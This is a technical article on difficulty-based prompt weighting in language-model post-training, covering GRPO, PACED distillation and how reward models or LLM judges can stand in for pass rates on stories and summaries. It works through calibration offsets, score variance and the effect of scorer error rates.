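# Reward models as stand-ins for correctness in creative writing and summarisation: noise, calibration and difficulty weighting

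## Difficulty-based weighting and the missing pass rate in open-ended tasks

Difficulty weighting is a technique for training language models that weights each task according to how often the model already succeeds at it. Developers use it in post-training, which follows the initial training on a large corpus of text and prepares a model for particular kinds of work. A model gains little from practising problems it always solves or never solves, so the training effort should go to the problems in between.

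A model's success rate on a mathematics problem is easy to measure. If the answer is 42 and three of the model's eight attempts end in 42, the success rate is 3/8. If the prompt is instead "write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter", there is no answer key to compare the eight stories with and no agreed definition of success. Summarisation is a partial exception because a reader can catch plain factual errors, but two accurate summaries of one article may differ in what they include, and people disagree about which is better. For both stories and summaries, a training method that needs a success rate has to take it from a stand-in, usually a second model that scores text roughly as people would.

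### Rollouts, pass rates and GRPO

The *policy* is the language model being trained, and a *rollout* is one response sampled from it. A *verifiable reward* is a score from an exact check, equal to 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The *pass rate*, p, is the fraction of the policy's rollouts on one prompt that earn a 1. It depends on both the prompt and the policy, so it changes as the policy learns.

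Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards runs in a loop, which Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lay out in four steps: sample a batch of prompts, generate several rollouts for each, score every rollout 0 or 1, and update the policy so that the better rollouts become more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is among the most popular algorithms for the last step. It converts each reward into an *advantage*, a signed number that sets how strongly to reinforce or discourage a rollout. In the form that Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, print, the advantage of rollout i is

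Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (s + ε)

where rᵢ is its reward, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group of rollouts on the same prompt, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct. Then μ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update.

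This formula already weights prompts by difficulty. Before the division by s, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − p, and correct rollouts make up a fraction p of the group, so the total push towards them is p(1 − p). Each wrong rollout has an advantage of −p, and wrong rollouts make up a fraction 1 − p, so the total push away from them is also p(1 − p). For 0/1 rewards, s equals √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it leaves √(p(1 − p)). Heckel and colleagues derive this as GRPO's effective prompt weight, and p(1 − p), up to a constant, as that of RLOO, a closely related method that skips the division. Both weights peak at p = 0.5 and fall to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

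Zhang and Zuo deliberately add a further weight, multiplying the advantage by a logistic function of the pass rate p. The weight rises from about 0.5 on prompts the policy always solves to 1.5 on prompts it never solves, and changes fastest at p = 0.75. For wrong rollouts, they use 1 − p in place of p. This gives extra weight to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

### PACED

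*PACED* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) extends pass-rate weighting to *distillation*, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The distillation loss is the gap between the two sets of probabilities, here a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Ordinary distillation weights every prompt's loss equally, but PACED multiplies each prompt's loss by a weight that depends on the student's pass rate.

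Preparation comes first. An outside expert model, gpt-oss-120b, solves the training problems, and the teacher rewrites each solution in its own words, so that the target resembles text a model of the student's family would naturally produce. Next the student attempts each problem eight times, and a script compares the eight final answers with the reference after tidying up differences of formatting. The fraction correct is p, and the weight is

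w(p) = p(1 − p)

With eight rollouts, the weight can take only five values. It is 0.25 for a problem with four correct answers, 0.23 for three or five, 0.19 for two or six, 0.11 for one or seven, and zero for none or eight. Xu and colleagues rescale the weights to average 1 and hold them fixed throughout training. They then run the distillation for two passes over the data.

The weight is a special case of w(p) = pᵅ(1 − p)ᵝ, which peaks at α/(α + β). Raising β relative to α moves the peak towards harder problems. Xu and colleagues justify this family partly by a theorem that bounds how much is lost if the curve is somewhat wrong, but the theorem starts from a measured pass rate p.

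The measurement concerns how well the updates from different problems agree. Each problem yields a gradient, the direction in which its loss would move the student's parameters. Xu and colleagues estimated pass rates from ten rollouts per problem, sorted the problems into ten bins by pass rate, and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for every bin:

SNR = ‖ḡ‖ / √(average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²)

Here gᵢ is the gradient from problem i, ḡ is the average gradient in the bin, and the double bars denote length. The ratio is high when the problems in a bin call for similar changes, and low when their gradients point in unrelated directions and cancel. It formed a bell curve that peaked near p = 0.5, both at the first training step and at step 20. The proposed explanation is that problems far beyond the student produce large gradients in nearly random directions. Mastered problems, on this account, may still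 need small corrections, but these differ between problems and average out. The measured SNR closely tracks √(p(1 − p)), and the paper's theory makes the best weight proportional to the square of the SNR, which gives p(1 − p).

This is good evidence of an effect at the extremes, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. The gradients come only from the output layer of one student, Qwen3-1.7B. Xu and colleagues also rescale the bars so that the tallest is 1, which lets readers compare shapes but hides the effect's size. The ratio also depends on how many problems share a bin. The average of n unrelated gradients shrinks only as 1/√n, so a bin with few problems will look more coherent than it is.

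### What the weighting gained

Xu and colleagues ran two main experiments. In the distillation track, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a Qwen3-8B teacher that had been trained with GRPO on mathematics. In the self-distillation track, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct learned from a frozen copy of itself. They compared PACED with unweighted distillation, a hard filter and AKL. The hard filter keeps problems with 0.2 ≤ p ≤ 0.8 (two to six correct answers out of eight) at full weight and drops the rest. AKL adjusts the loss for each token according to how much the teacher and student differ, and doesn't use pass rates.

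The tests were MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a much harder competition. Xu and colleagues measured forgetting by how many percentage points each model lost on 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distillation* | | | | |
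| Unweighted | 76.8 | 21.2 | 17.0 | 2.9 |
| Hard filter | 78.5 | 23.7 | 18.8 | 1.4 |
| AKL | 77.6 | 23.9 | 19.1 | 1.7 |
| PACED | 79.4 | 25.1 | 20.6 | 1.4 |
| *Self-distillation* | | | | |
| Unweighted | 88.9 | 25.3 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| Hard filter | 92.0 | 28.9 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| AKL | 91.4 | 28.2 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| PACED | 93.7 | 31.6 | 25.1 | 0.6 |

PACED beats unweighted distillation everywhere, by 3.6 points on AIME 2025 in the distillation track and 8.2 in the self-distillation track, and it cuts forgetting by roughly half or more. A replication with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The hard filter delivers half of the AIME 2025 gain in distillation (1.8 of 3.6 points) and about three fifths in self-distillation (5.1 of 8.2). On forgetting, it ties with PACED in one track and does slightly better in the other. This is encouraging for work without an answer key, because a stand-in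 that could only sort prompts into "too easy", "too hard" and "in between" might already recover much of the benefit.

The smooth curve's lead over the filter is less secure. One year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so with eight samples each, 1.8 points is about four responses out of 240. Evaluation noise can be of similar size even on larger tests. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, scored the same model twice on MATH-500 and got 74.85 and 73.90. Still, PACED beat the filter in all six mathematics comparisons.

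AKL doesn't require a judgement of whether an answer is correct, so in principle it could be used on story prompts unchanged. On AIME 2025 it finished 1.5 points behind PACED in distillation and 3.6 behind in self-distillation. Those margins are a rough estimate, for mathematics, of how much performance is lost without a pass rate. A noisy substitute for the pass rate would be worth using only if it lost less than that.

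Further trials by Xu and colleagues show that the method is sensitive to how well p is estimated. With four rollouts instead of eight, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.6% to 19.5%; with sixteen it rose to 21.8%. Small samples are especially harmful when the pass rate is low. A problem that the student solves 5% of the time will show no correct answers in eight tries about two times in three, and it then gets a weight of exactly zero. Estimates also become outdated as the student improves. Over 300 steps, the share of problems with a pass rate above 0.8 grew from 32% to 74%. Recomputing the weights every 50 steps raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 25.1% to 28.5%. Any stand-in for correctness would therefore have to score a lot of text, ideally evaluating each prompt more than once during training.

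It is also not settled that weighting should favour the middle of the range. Setting α = 1 and β = 2, which favours harder problems, raised the MATH-500 score from 79.4% to 80.8% but increased forgetting from 1.4 to 2.1 points. Heckel and colleagues found a larger effect in reinforcement learning from scratch, using a 3-billion-parameter base model that began with about 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Weights that favour hard prompts raised its accuracy to about 80%, while GRPO and RLOO levelled off near 74%. The choice of weight made no notable difference for models that had already had supervised training and could solve 30–40% of the problems. A model being trained to write stories or summaries can usually write passable ones before that training, which looks more like the second case, though Heckel and colleagues tested only tasks with exact answers.

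The same restriction applies to PACED, which trains only on mathematics problems and uses MMLU only to measure what the student forgets. Xu and colleagues list this among their limitations. The pass rate requires a yes-or-no verdict on every rollout, and creative writing, summarisation and general instruction following have no unambiguous one. Extending the method to these tasks would require a proxy, such as a reward model's score or a language model's judgment. Xu and colleagues did not test such a proxy, which they say "introduces its own noise and calibration challenges".

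In open-ended tasks, PACED lacks a source only for its weight. Its distillation loss compares two models' token probabilities, so it can be computed as easily on a story as on a proof. GRPO has a larger gap because its reward also comes from the checker. The same proxy must therefore rank the rollouts and, through the spread of the rewards, set the weight of the whole prompt.

### Three kinds of proxy

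The oldest of the proxies in wide use is the scalar reward model. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The model maps a prompt x and a response y to a single number r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry assumption turns a pair of such numbers into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

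Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the other. The loss is small when the model puts the preferred response well ahead and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when it has the order wrong. Only the difference between two scores enters, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor accordingly describe such scores as meaningful only within a single prompt. That is awkward for difficulty weighting, whose whole purpose is to compare one prompt with another. The probability also answers a different question from the pass rate. It is the chance that one story beats another, and both may be bad.

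An LLM judge needs no special training. A developer prompts a general language model to grade a response, say from 1 to 10, or to pick the better of two, then uses either the written verdict or the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict. A grade looks like an absolute measure, so a developer could compute a pass rate by counting, for example, every grade of 7 or above as a pass. But Agnihotri and Kapoor, summarising earlier work, describe judges' probabilities as badly overconfident and sensitive to the order in which the options appear.

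The third kind, the generative reward model, is a language model, often trained for the purpose, that writes out reasoning or a critique before giving its verdict. Developers often give it a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. A rubric for a summary might require that it mention the main finding and add nothing absent from the source. The distinction between a generative reward model and an LLM judge is loose, since an ordinary judge can also follow a rubric. A rubric has some appeal for difficulty weighting because it breaks a vague question into smaller yes-or-no questions, and the fraction of criteria a response meets always lies between 0 and 1.

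However, a fixed range does not guarantee that scores are well calibrated. *QUEST* (2026) describes training agents to research a question and write a long report, which an LLM judge scores against a rubric for that task. The judge also scores a reference report as an anchor. When the developers removed the anchor in a preliminary test, roughly half of the responses received scores close to 1. A trainer who treated those scores as success rates would conclude that the agent had mastered many tasks, and weighting by p(1 − p) would nearly remove those tasks from training. *QUEST* also illustrates noise, since using a different model as judge changed the ranking of three candidate reports in 17 of 45 tasks.

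Leading developers have moved towards generative reward models. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and now uses rubric-guided data with a generative reward model. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with a rubric-based reward from the model's critique of its own output. For its successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor describe an agentic judge that writes a rubric and then ranks candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also covers GLM-5, whose criteria for chat and role-play data include creativity and expressiveness, and cautions that developers often document these practices only in part.

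These designs are better suited to ranking rollouts than to estimating difficulty. A tournament among eight stories ranks them, which is enough for a group-relative method such as GRPO, but it gives no pass rate. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate is one half on every prompt, easy or hard. When a policy judges itself, its scores on a prompt may rise because the stories have improved or because the judge has become more lenient. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 report leaves finer handling of calibrated uncertainty to future work.

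## Turning reward-model scores into an estimate of difficulty

A reward model returns a real number for each rollout, but difficulty weighting needs one number for each prompt. For a group of G rollouts y₁, …, y_G on prompt x, with scores r(x, yᵢ), four natural summaries are the share of rollouts scoring above a threshold, the mean score, the win rate against a reference response, and the variance of the scores. The choice hardly matters with a checker's 0/1 rewards, because the share above a threshold of 0.5 and the mean both equal the pass rate p, and the variance equals p(1 − p). With a learned model's scores, the choice can change which prompts get the most weight.

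### Threshold shares and mean scores

The threshold share copies the pass rate most directly. A developer picks a score τ and counts every rollout above it as a pass:

p̂(x) = (number of rollouts with r(x, yᵢ) > τ) / G

The result is the fraction of the policy's outputs that pass the threshold τ. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can be used directly as p in p(1 − p). It is comparable across prompts only if a score of τ represents the same quality in a sonnet as in a news summary.

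The mean score needs no bar:

m(x) = (1/G) Σ r(x, yᵢ)

The mean score measures the average quality of the rollouts. It keeps information that a threshold discards, such as whether the failures were near misses, but it can be the same for eight middling stories as for four excellent and four bad ones. To use the mean as a success rate, a developer has to map it onto the range from 0 to 1, for instance by dividing a judge's ten-point grades by ten. This mapping only works if the scale has the same zero point and the same unit on every prompt.

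### The offset that training leaves free

Bradley–Terry training does not supply a common zero point. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any labelled pair,

r′(x, y₊) − r′(x, y₋) = r(x, y₊) + c(x) − r(x, y₋) − c(x) = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

The loss is −log σ of this difference, so it is the same for r′ as for r on every pair. A developer therefore can't distinguish the two sets of scores by collecting more comparisons within prompts. The threshold share and the mean score both depend on a zero point that training does not fix.

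Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard proof for pairs, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, extends it to rankings of any length. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that r and r′ lead to the same optimal policy when training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which explains why the offset has done little harm in ordinary use. The offset doesn't affect GRPO either, because it shifts each rᵢ and the group mean μ equally and so cancels out of every advantage. Even a reward model that is excellent for choosing which of eight stories to reinforce can therefore be a poor guide to how hard the prompt was.

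In practice, a neural network tends to score similar inputs similarly, so the offset it gives each prompt isn't arbitrary. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes how this smoothness helps score differences generalise beyond the labelled pairs. It also explains that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The Bradley–Terry objective doesn't ensure that offsets carry information about response quality, but *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that real offsets carry some.

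### What an offset does to the weight

Suppose the quality of a policy's stories on some prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a story passes if its quality exceeds 0. The true pass rate is 0.5 and the weight p(1 − p) is 0.25, the highest possible. Now let a reward model measure quality perfectly except for an offset c, and leave the threshold at 0. The estimated pass rate becomes

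p̂ = P(quality + c > 0) = Φ(c)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An offset of +1 gives an estimate of 0.84 and cuts the weight from 0.25 to 0.13. An offset of +2 gives 0.98 and a weight of 0.02. The stories are the same and the reward model still ranks every pair of them correctly, yet the prompt has lost about nine tenths of its influence. With eight rollouts the outcome is harsher still: at an offset of +2, all eight clear the threshold about 83% of the time, and the weight is then exactly zero.

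Offsets can also inflate a weight. The table adds a harder prompt, on which only 16% of the policy's stories truly pass.

| Offset | Estimate (true p = 0.50) | Weight | Estimate (true p = 0.16) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| +1 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

At +1 the harder prompt receives the larger weight, which reverses the correct order. A developer could correct an offset shared by every prompt by raising the threshold by that amount, but no single threshold can correct offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. The mean score has the same weakness, since an offset of c raises it by c.

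Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a threshold set on one collection of responses can keep a much larger share of another. They set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in half of HelpSteer, a collection of responses with human ratings for helpfulness. For five of the six reward models they tested, the same threshold kept 26–35% of the other half but 46–60% of HelpSteer2, a later collection. The two collections draw their responses from different sources, so part of the increase may reflect better responses, but a developer couldn't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

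### Ways to pin the offset down

Different training data can fix the offset. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model trained on individual responses labelled good or bad learns the log-odds that a response is good. Applying σ to its score gives the probability that the response is good, and the average of these probabilities over rollouts directly estimates the pass rate. Numerical ratings have a similar effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that a squared-error loss against ratings pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. But both methods need absolute judgments, and Zhao points out that a rater who can't choose between a 7.3 and an 8.1 may still be confident about which of two responses is better.

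*Helping or Herding?* (2023), which combines several reward models into an ensemble, keeps the pairwise labels and adds a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

η · (r(x, y₊) + r(x, y₋))²

The Bradley–Terry term doesn't depend on the offset, so the penalty alone determines the offset, and the penalty is smallest when the two scores average zero. This makes scores from different ensemble members comparable, but it doesn't help estimate difficulty, because it pushes every prompt towards the same average score, whether the training responses to that prompt were good or bad.

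A third remedy is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons. The loss for a cross-prompt pair contains c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the offsets no longer cancel, and enough of these pairs put all the prompts on one scale. The paper models the scores on each prompt as normal, with their own mean and spread, and shows that the scores in cross-prompt pairs are further apart on average, which should make the pairs easier to label. For example, if the scores on two prompts each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 2 points apart, the expected gap is about 2.1 points across prompts and 1.1 within one. It is unclear, though, whether readers can consistently judge between responses as different as a sonnet about grief and a limerick about a goat.

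### Win rates against a reference

A developer who already has a Bradley–Terry model can remove the offset without retraining, by scoring a reference response to the same prompt and comparing each rollout with it:

q(x) = (1/G) Σ σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, y_ref))

Each term is the estimated probability that a reader would prefer the rollout to the reference, so q estimates the policy's expected win rate. A cruder version counts 1 for every rollout that outscores the reference and 0 for the rest. Either way, the arbitrary offset c(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Wang and colleagues define a "good" response by this comparison because any non-linear function of the raw scores, such as a threshold, would depend on the offset.

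The drawback is that "difficulty" now depends on the quality of the reference. In the normal example, if a story wins whenever it is better than the reference, a reference of average quality gives a win rate of 0.5. A reference one standard deviation better gives 0.16, and one two standard deviations better gives 0.02. A strong reference therefore has the same numerical effect as a negative offset. The advantage is that a developer can choose the references, whereas the offsets are a by-product of training.

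If one strong model writes all the references in the same way, the win rate measures how far the policy lags behind that model on each prompt, which is a coherent notion of difficulty. If the references are a mixed collection of human stories, a prompt will look harder the better its reference happens to be. If each prompt has only one reference, an error in that reference's score also affects every comparison on the prompt and so acts as a new offset. Averaging over several references reduces that error, but the result still depends on who wrote them. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of machine-written references from each response's score, the quality of the responses they then selected varied with the model that had written the references.

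Wang and colleagues took their reference scores from the policy itself. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before reward training and used the 85th percentile score as the reference. This suited their aim of reshaping the reward so that training concentrates on poor responses, but it would not initially distinguish hard prompts from easy ones. On each prompt, about 15% of the initial policy's responses would score above the reference, so every prompt would start with a weight of about 0.13. Any later differences in weight would reflect how much the policy had improved on each prompt since the start.

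The extreme case is to compare the current policy with itself, as in the tournaments described earlier. The average win rate is then one half, however well or badly the policy handles the prompt.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, prove a stronger result. They define a response's "calibrated reward" as the share of a policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, whereas "calibrated" usually means that probabilities match frequencies. If ties never occur, the calibrated rewards of a policy's own samples are uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the policy and the reward model. Their variance is therefore always 1/12, and no other summary of them can reveal difficulty either. Ranking within a prompt removes the offset and scale of the scores, but it also removes any record of how good the responses were overall.

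If the comparison samples are frozen while the policy trains, this identity no longer holds after the first update, but the result again measures progress. This approach also needs many samples. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 frozen responses per prompt, which by their error bound puts the estimated shares within 0.14 of the true ones with 95% probability. With eight responses the bound is 0.48, which is almost no guarantee.

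### Reward variance

The variance of the scores needs neither a threshold nor a reference:

v(x) = (1/(G − 1)) Σ (r(x, yᵢ) − m(x))²

It measures how much the rollouts differ from one another, and the offset cancels because it shifts every score and the mean alike. For a 0/1 reward the link with difficulty is exact. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of r² is p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VCRL*, a method for choosing mathematics problems during training, give the version for a finite group. If k of G rollouts are correct, then

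v = k(G − k) / (G(G − 1))

This equals p̂(1 − p̂) times G/(G − 1) and is largest when half the rollouts are correct. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, likewise treat a prompt's reward variance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as its learning signal.

For continuous rewards between 0 and 1, the variance (dividing by G, not G − 1) can be lower than m(1 − m), because r² is at most r. The two are equal only when every reward is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a judge gives all eight stories on one prompt a score of 0.5. Then m(1 − m) is 0.25, the highest possible weight, but the variance is zero. On a second prompt, the judge gives four stories 0.8 and four 1.0, so m(1 − m) is 0.09 and the variance is 0.01. Weighting by m(1 − m) therefore favours the first prompt, while weighting by the variance drops it.

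For unbounded scores, the variance need not be related to success. In the normal example, raising the average quality from −2 to +2 raises the true pass rate from 0.02 to 0.98, but the variance stays at 1. The peak in variance at medium difficulty comes from 0/1 scoring, because 0/1 scores barely vary when nearly every rollout passes or nearly every rollout fails.

Variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant, so doubling the scores quadruples the weight without changing any ranking. A constant that is the same on every prompt cancels out when the developer rescales the weights to average 1. But the scale also varies between prompts, because a Bradley–Terry score gap is the log-odds that readers prefer one response to the other. The gap is wide where readers agree and narrow where their tastes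 differ. If 90% of readers prefer the better of two summaries, the gap is 2.2 points. If 60% prefer the better of two poems, the gap is 0.4 points, and the variance is about 29 times smaller. Giving less weight to prompts on which readers disagree may be sensible, but it has little to do with how hard those prompts are for the policy.

The scale of the scores reflects more than agreement among annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that preference datasets usually record a single verdict for each pair. In principle, a model can keep improving its fit to such data by widening the gaps between scores without limit, and mainly the smoothness of the network keeps those gaps finite. Two reward models with identical rankings could therefore produce scores with quite different variances. With 0/1 rewards, a developer can divide by the known maximum, but unbounded scores have no maximum.

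The variance of a group's scores indicates whether the responses differ enough to compare. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so eight stories whose scores differ by hundredths of a point receive advantages as large as eight whose scores differ by several points. Requiring a minimum variance would screen out groups with nearly identical scores. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't estimate difficulty as the pass rate does.

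### What competence means without a pass mark

In mathematics, the pass rate has a clear meaning because correctness is well defined. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on open-ended tasks using written criteria, observes that creativity is hard to define precisely beyond novelty and usefulness. Neither of those has a set threshold for passing, so a developer who calls a policy "80% competent" at short stories has to define what that means.

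A developer can define competence as meeting a chosen standard, such as a grade of 7 or six of eight rubric criteria. The choice is arbitrary, as it is for most examination pass marks, but a fixed standard lets the developer compare prompts and follow one prompt over time. This suits summarisation fairly well, because most readers would accept a standard such as "states the main finding and adds nothing false". For stories, the level of the standard matters more. A low standard concentrates training on prompts where the policy struggles to be coherent, a high one concentrates it on prompts where the policy is already nearly excellent, and a developer can't tell from the scores which is better.

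Competence can also be relative, measured by how often readers prefer a policy's work to another writer's. This matches the data that reward models learn from, and it has no ceiling, since a developer can always choose a stronger writer for comparison. However, the pass rate then depends on the references as well as the policy, so changing the references can change the pass rate even if the policy stays the same. Wang and colleagues combine the two views by recommending a reference response that is good, that the model can plausibly achieve, and that lies where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For difficulty weighting, a fixed set of references from one capable writer comes closest to meeting those conditions while keeping prompts comparable.

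On either view, the low weights at the ends of the p(1 − p) curve are harder to justify for stories than for mathematics. In mathematics, a policy that always solves a problem has nothing left to correct in its answer, and one that never solves it gets the same 0/1 reward every time, which leaves no differences to learn from. But a policy that always beats its reference story can still write better ones, and if it always loses, some of its drafts are still better than others, which a continuous score can detect. Xu and colleagues found poorly aligned gradients at both ends, which would still be a reason to shrink the weight there if stories behave like mathematics problems in that respect.

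## What scoring errors do to difficulty weights

Even after a developer has settled on a standard and corrected the prompt offsets, the reward model will still pass some bad stories and fail some good ones. These errors do the most damage when the true pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If a policy never writes an acceptable sonnet, even two false passes out of eight make a hopeless prompt look promising.

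### False passes and false failures

Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that the scorer passes a response that falls short of the standard. Let b be the false-negative rate, the probability that it fails a response that meets the standard. A rollout can pass because it is good and the scorer recognises it, with probability p(1 − b), or because it is bad and the scorer misses it, with probability (1 − p)a. The observed pass rate is the sum:

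q = a + (1 − a − b)p

As p runs from 0 to 1, q runs only from a to 1 − b. With 30% errors both ways, a hopeless prompt (p = 0) has q = 0.3 and a weight of 0.21, against a maximum of 0.25. When the two error rates have the same value e, the observed weight is

q(1 − q) = e(1 − e) + (1 − 2e)² p(1 − p)

This is a constant plus a fraction of the correct weight. At a 10% error rate, the constant is 0.09 and the fraction is 64%. At 30%, the constant is 0.21 and the fraction is only 16%, so the weight barely changes with difficulty.

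| True pass rate | No errors | 10% both ways | 30% both ways | 30% false positives only | 30% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Unequal false positive and false negative rates also move the peak of the weighting. With 30% false positives and no false negatives, the measured pass rate q reaches 0.5 when the true pass rate p is 0.29, so the weighting favours harder prompts and gives a weight of 0.21 to prompts the policy never gets right. A scorer that is too strict shifts the peak towards easier prompts, so training continues on prompts the policy has already mastered.

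Real reward models can make one kind of error much more often than the other. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of three reward models after converting their scores to pass-or-fail verdicts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, AceMath-7B-RM passed 2% of wrong answers but failed 39% of correct ones. Those rates put the peak weight at p = 0.82 and give a problem that the policy always solves a weight of 0.24. On the programming problems in APPS, RM-Mistral-7B passed 53% of wrong programs and failed 23% of correct ones. Its observed pass rate starts above one half and rises with p, so the weight is highest for problems the policy never solves (p = 0) and falls as p rises to 1. The test set's wrong answers were correct ones with altered numbers or added bugs, so the error rates on a policy's own mistakes could differ.

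### Correcting the pass rate

A developer who knows a and b can solve the equation for the true pass rate:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

The corrected estimate is right on average, but dividing by 1 − a − b increases its random error. The division multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − a − b)². When both error rates are 30%, the variance increases by a factor of 6.25 and the standard deviation by a factor of 2.5.

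Estimates from eight rollouts have a fair amount of random error, and the correction magnifies it. At p = 0.5, an exact checker's estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.25/8), or 0.18. With 30% errors, q is also 0.5 and has the same standard deviation, but the correction raises this to 0.44. Reducing it to 0.18 would take 50 rollouts per prompt.

Sampling error scatters the weights without favouring any level of difficulty. Small samples from an exact checker lower the average of p̂(1 − p̂) by one eighth on every prompt, so the reduction disappears when the developer rescales the weights to average 1. More rollouts also reduce the scatter. Scoring errors, however, raise a hopeless prompt's estimate by 0.3 on average, however many rollouts the developer uses.

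The corrected estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1. With eight rollouts and a 30% error rate, three, four and five passes give estimates of 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81, but two passes give −0.13 and six give 1.13. If the developer clips the estimates to between 0 and 1, only prompts with three to five passes keep any weight. A hopeless prompt (p = 0) gets that many passes 44% of the time, and a prompt with p = 0.5 does so 71% of the time. On average, the hopeless prompt then gets 59% as much weight as the prompt with p = 0.5, compared with 84% without correction and none with an exact checker.

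### What a reported accuracy implies

Evaluations of reward models on stories usually report pairwise accuracy, not a and b. One assumption connects the two. Suppose that quality and score are jointly normal across the responses to a prompt, with correlation ρ. The differences in quality and score between two responses are then jointly normal with the same correlation, and a standard result gives the probability that they have the same sign:

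accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 70% means ρ = 0.59. An accuracy of 60% means 0.31, and 80% means 0.81.

The same formula gives the probability that a score falls on the correct side of the pass mark when half the responses truly pass. On a prompt with p = 0.5, a reward model with 70% accuracy therefore fails 30% of the responses that should pass and passes 30% of those that should fail. It makes fewer false passes on harder prompts, because a scoring error usually changes the verdict only when the response is close to the pass mark, and most responses to a hard prompt are far below it.

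To see how much this helps, measure quality in standard deviations above the pass mark and let its average on some prompt be m, so that p = Φ(m). If the score is quality plus an independent error, and the correlation is ρ, the score has mean m and standard deviation 1/ρ. The observed pass rate is then

q = Φ(ρm)

At m = −2, the true pass rate is 0.02 and the correct weight is 0.02. With ρ = 0.59, q is 0.12 and the weight is 0.11, about five times what it should be. A constant 30% error rate would give a weight of 0.21, so assuming a constant error rate overstates the harm at the extremes.

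A reward model's published accuracy may also overstate its accuracy on a policy's rollouts. Test pairs often come from different writers or models, while rollouts on one prompt tend to resemble each other. If the spread in quality halves and the scoring error stays the same, an accuracy of 70% falls to 61%.

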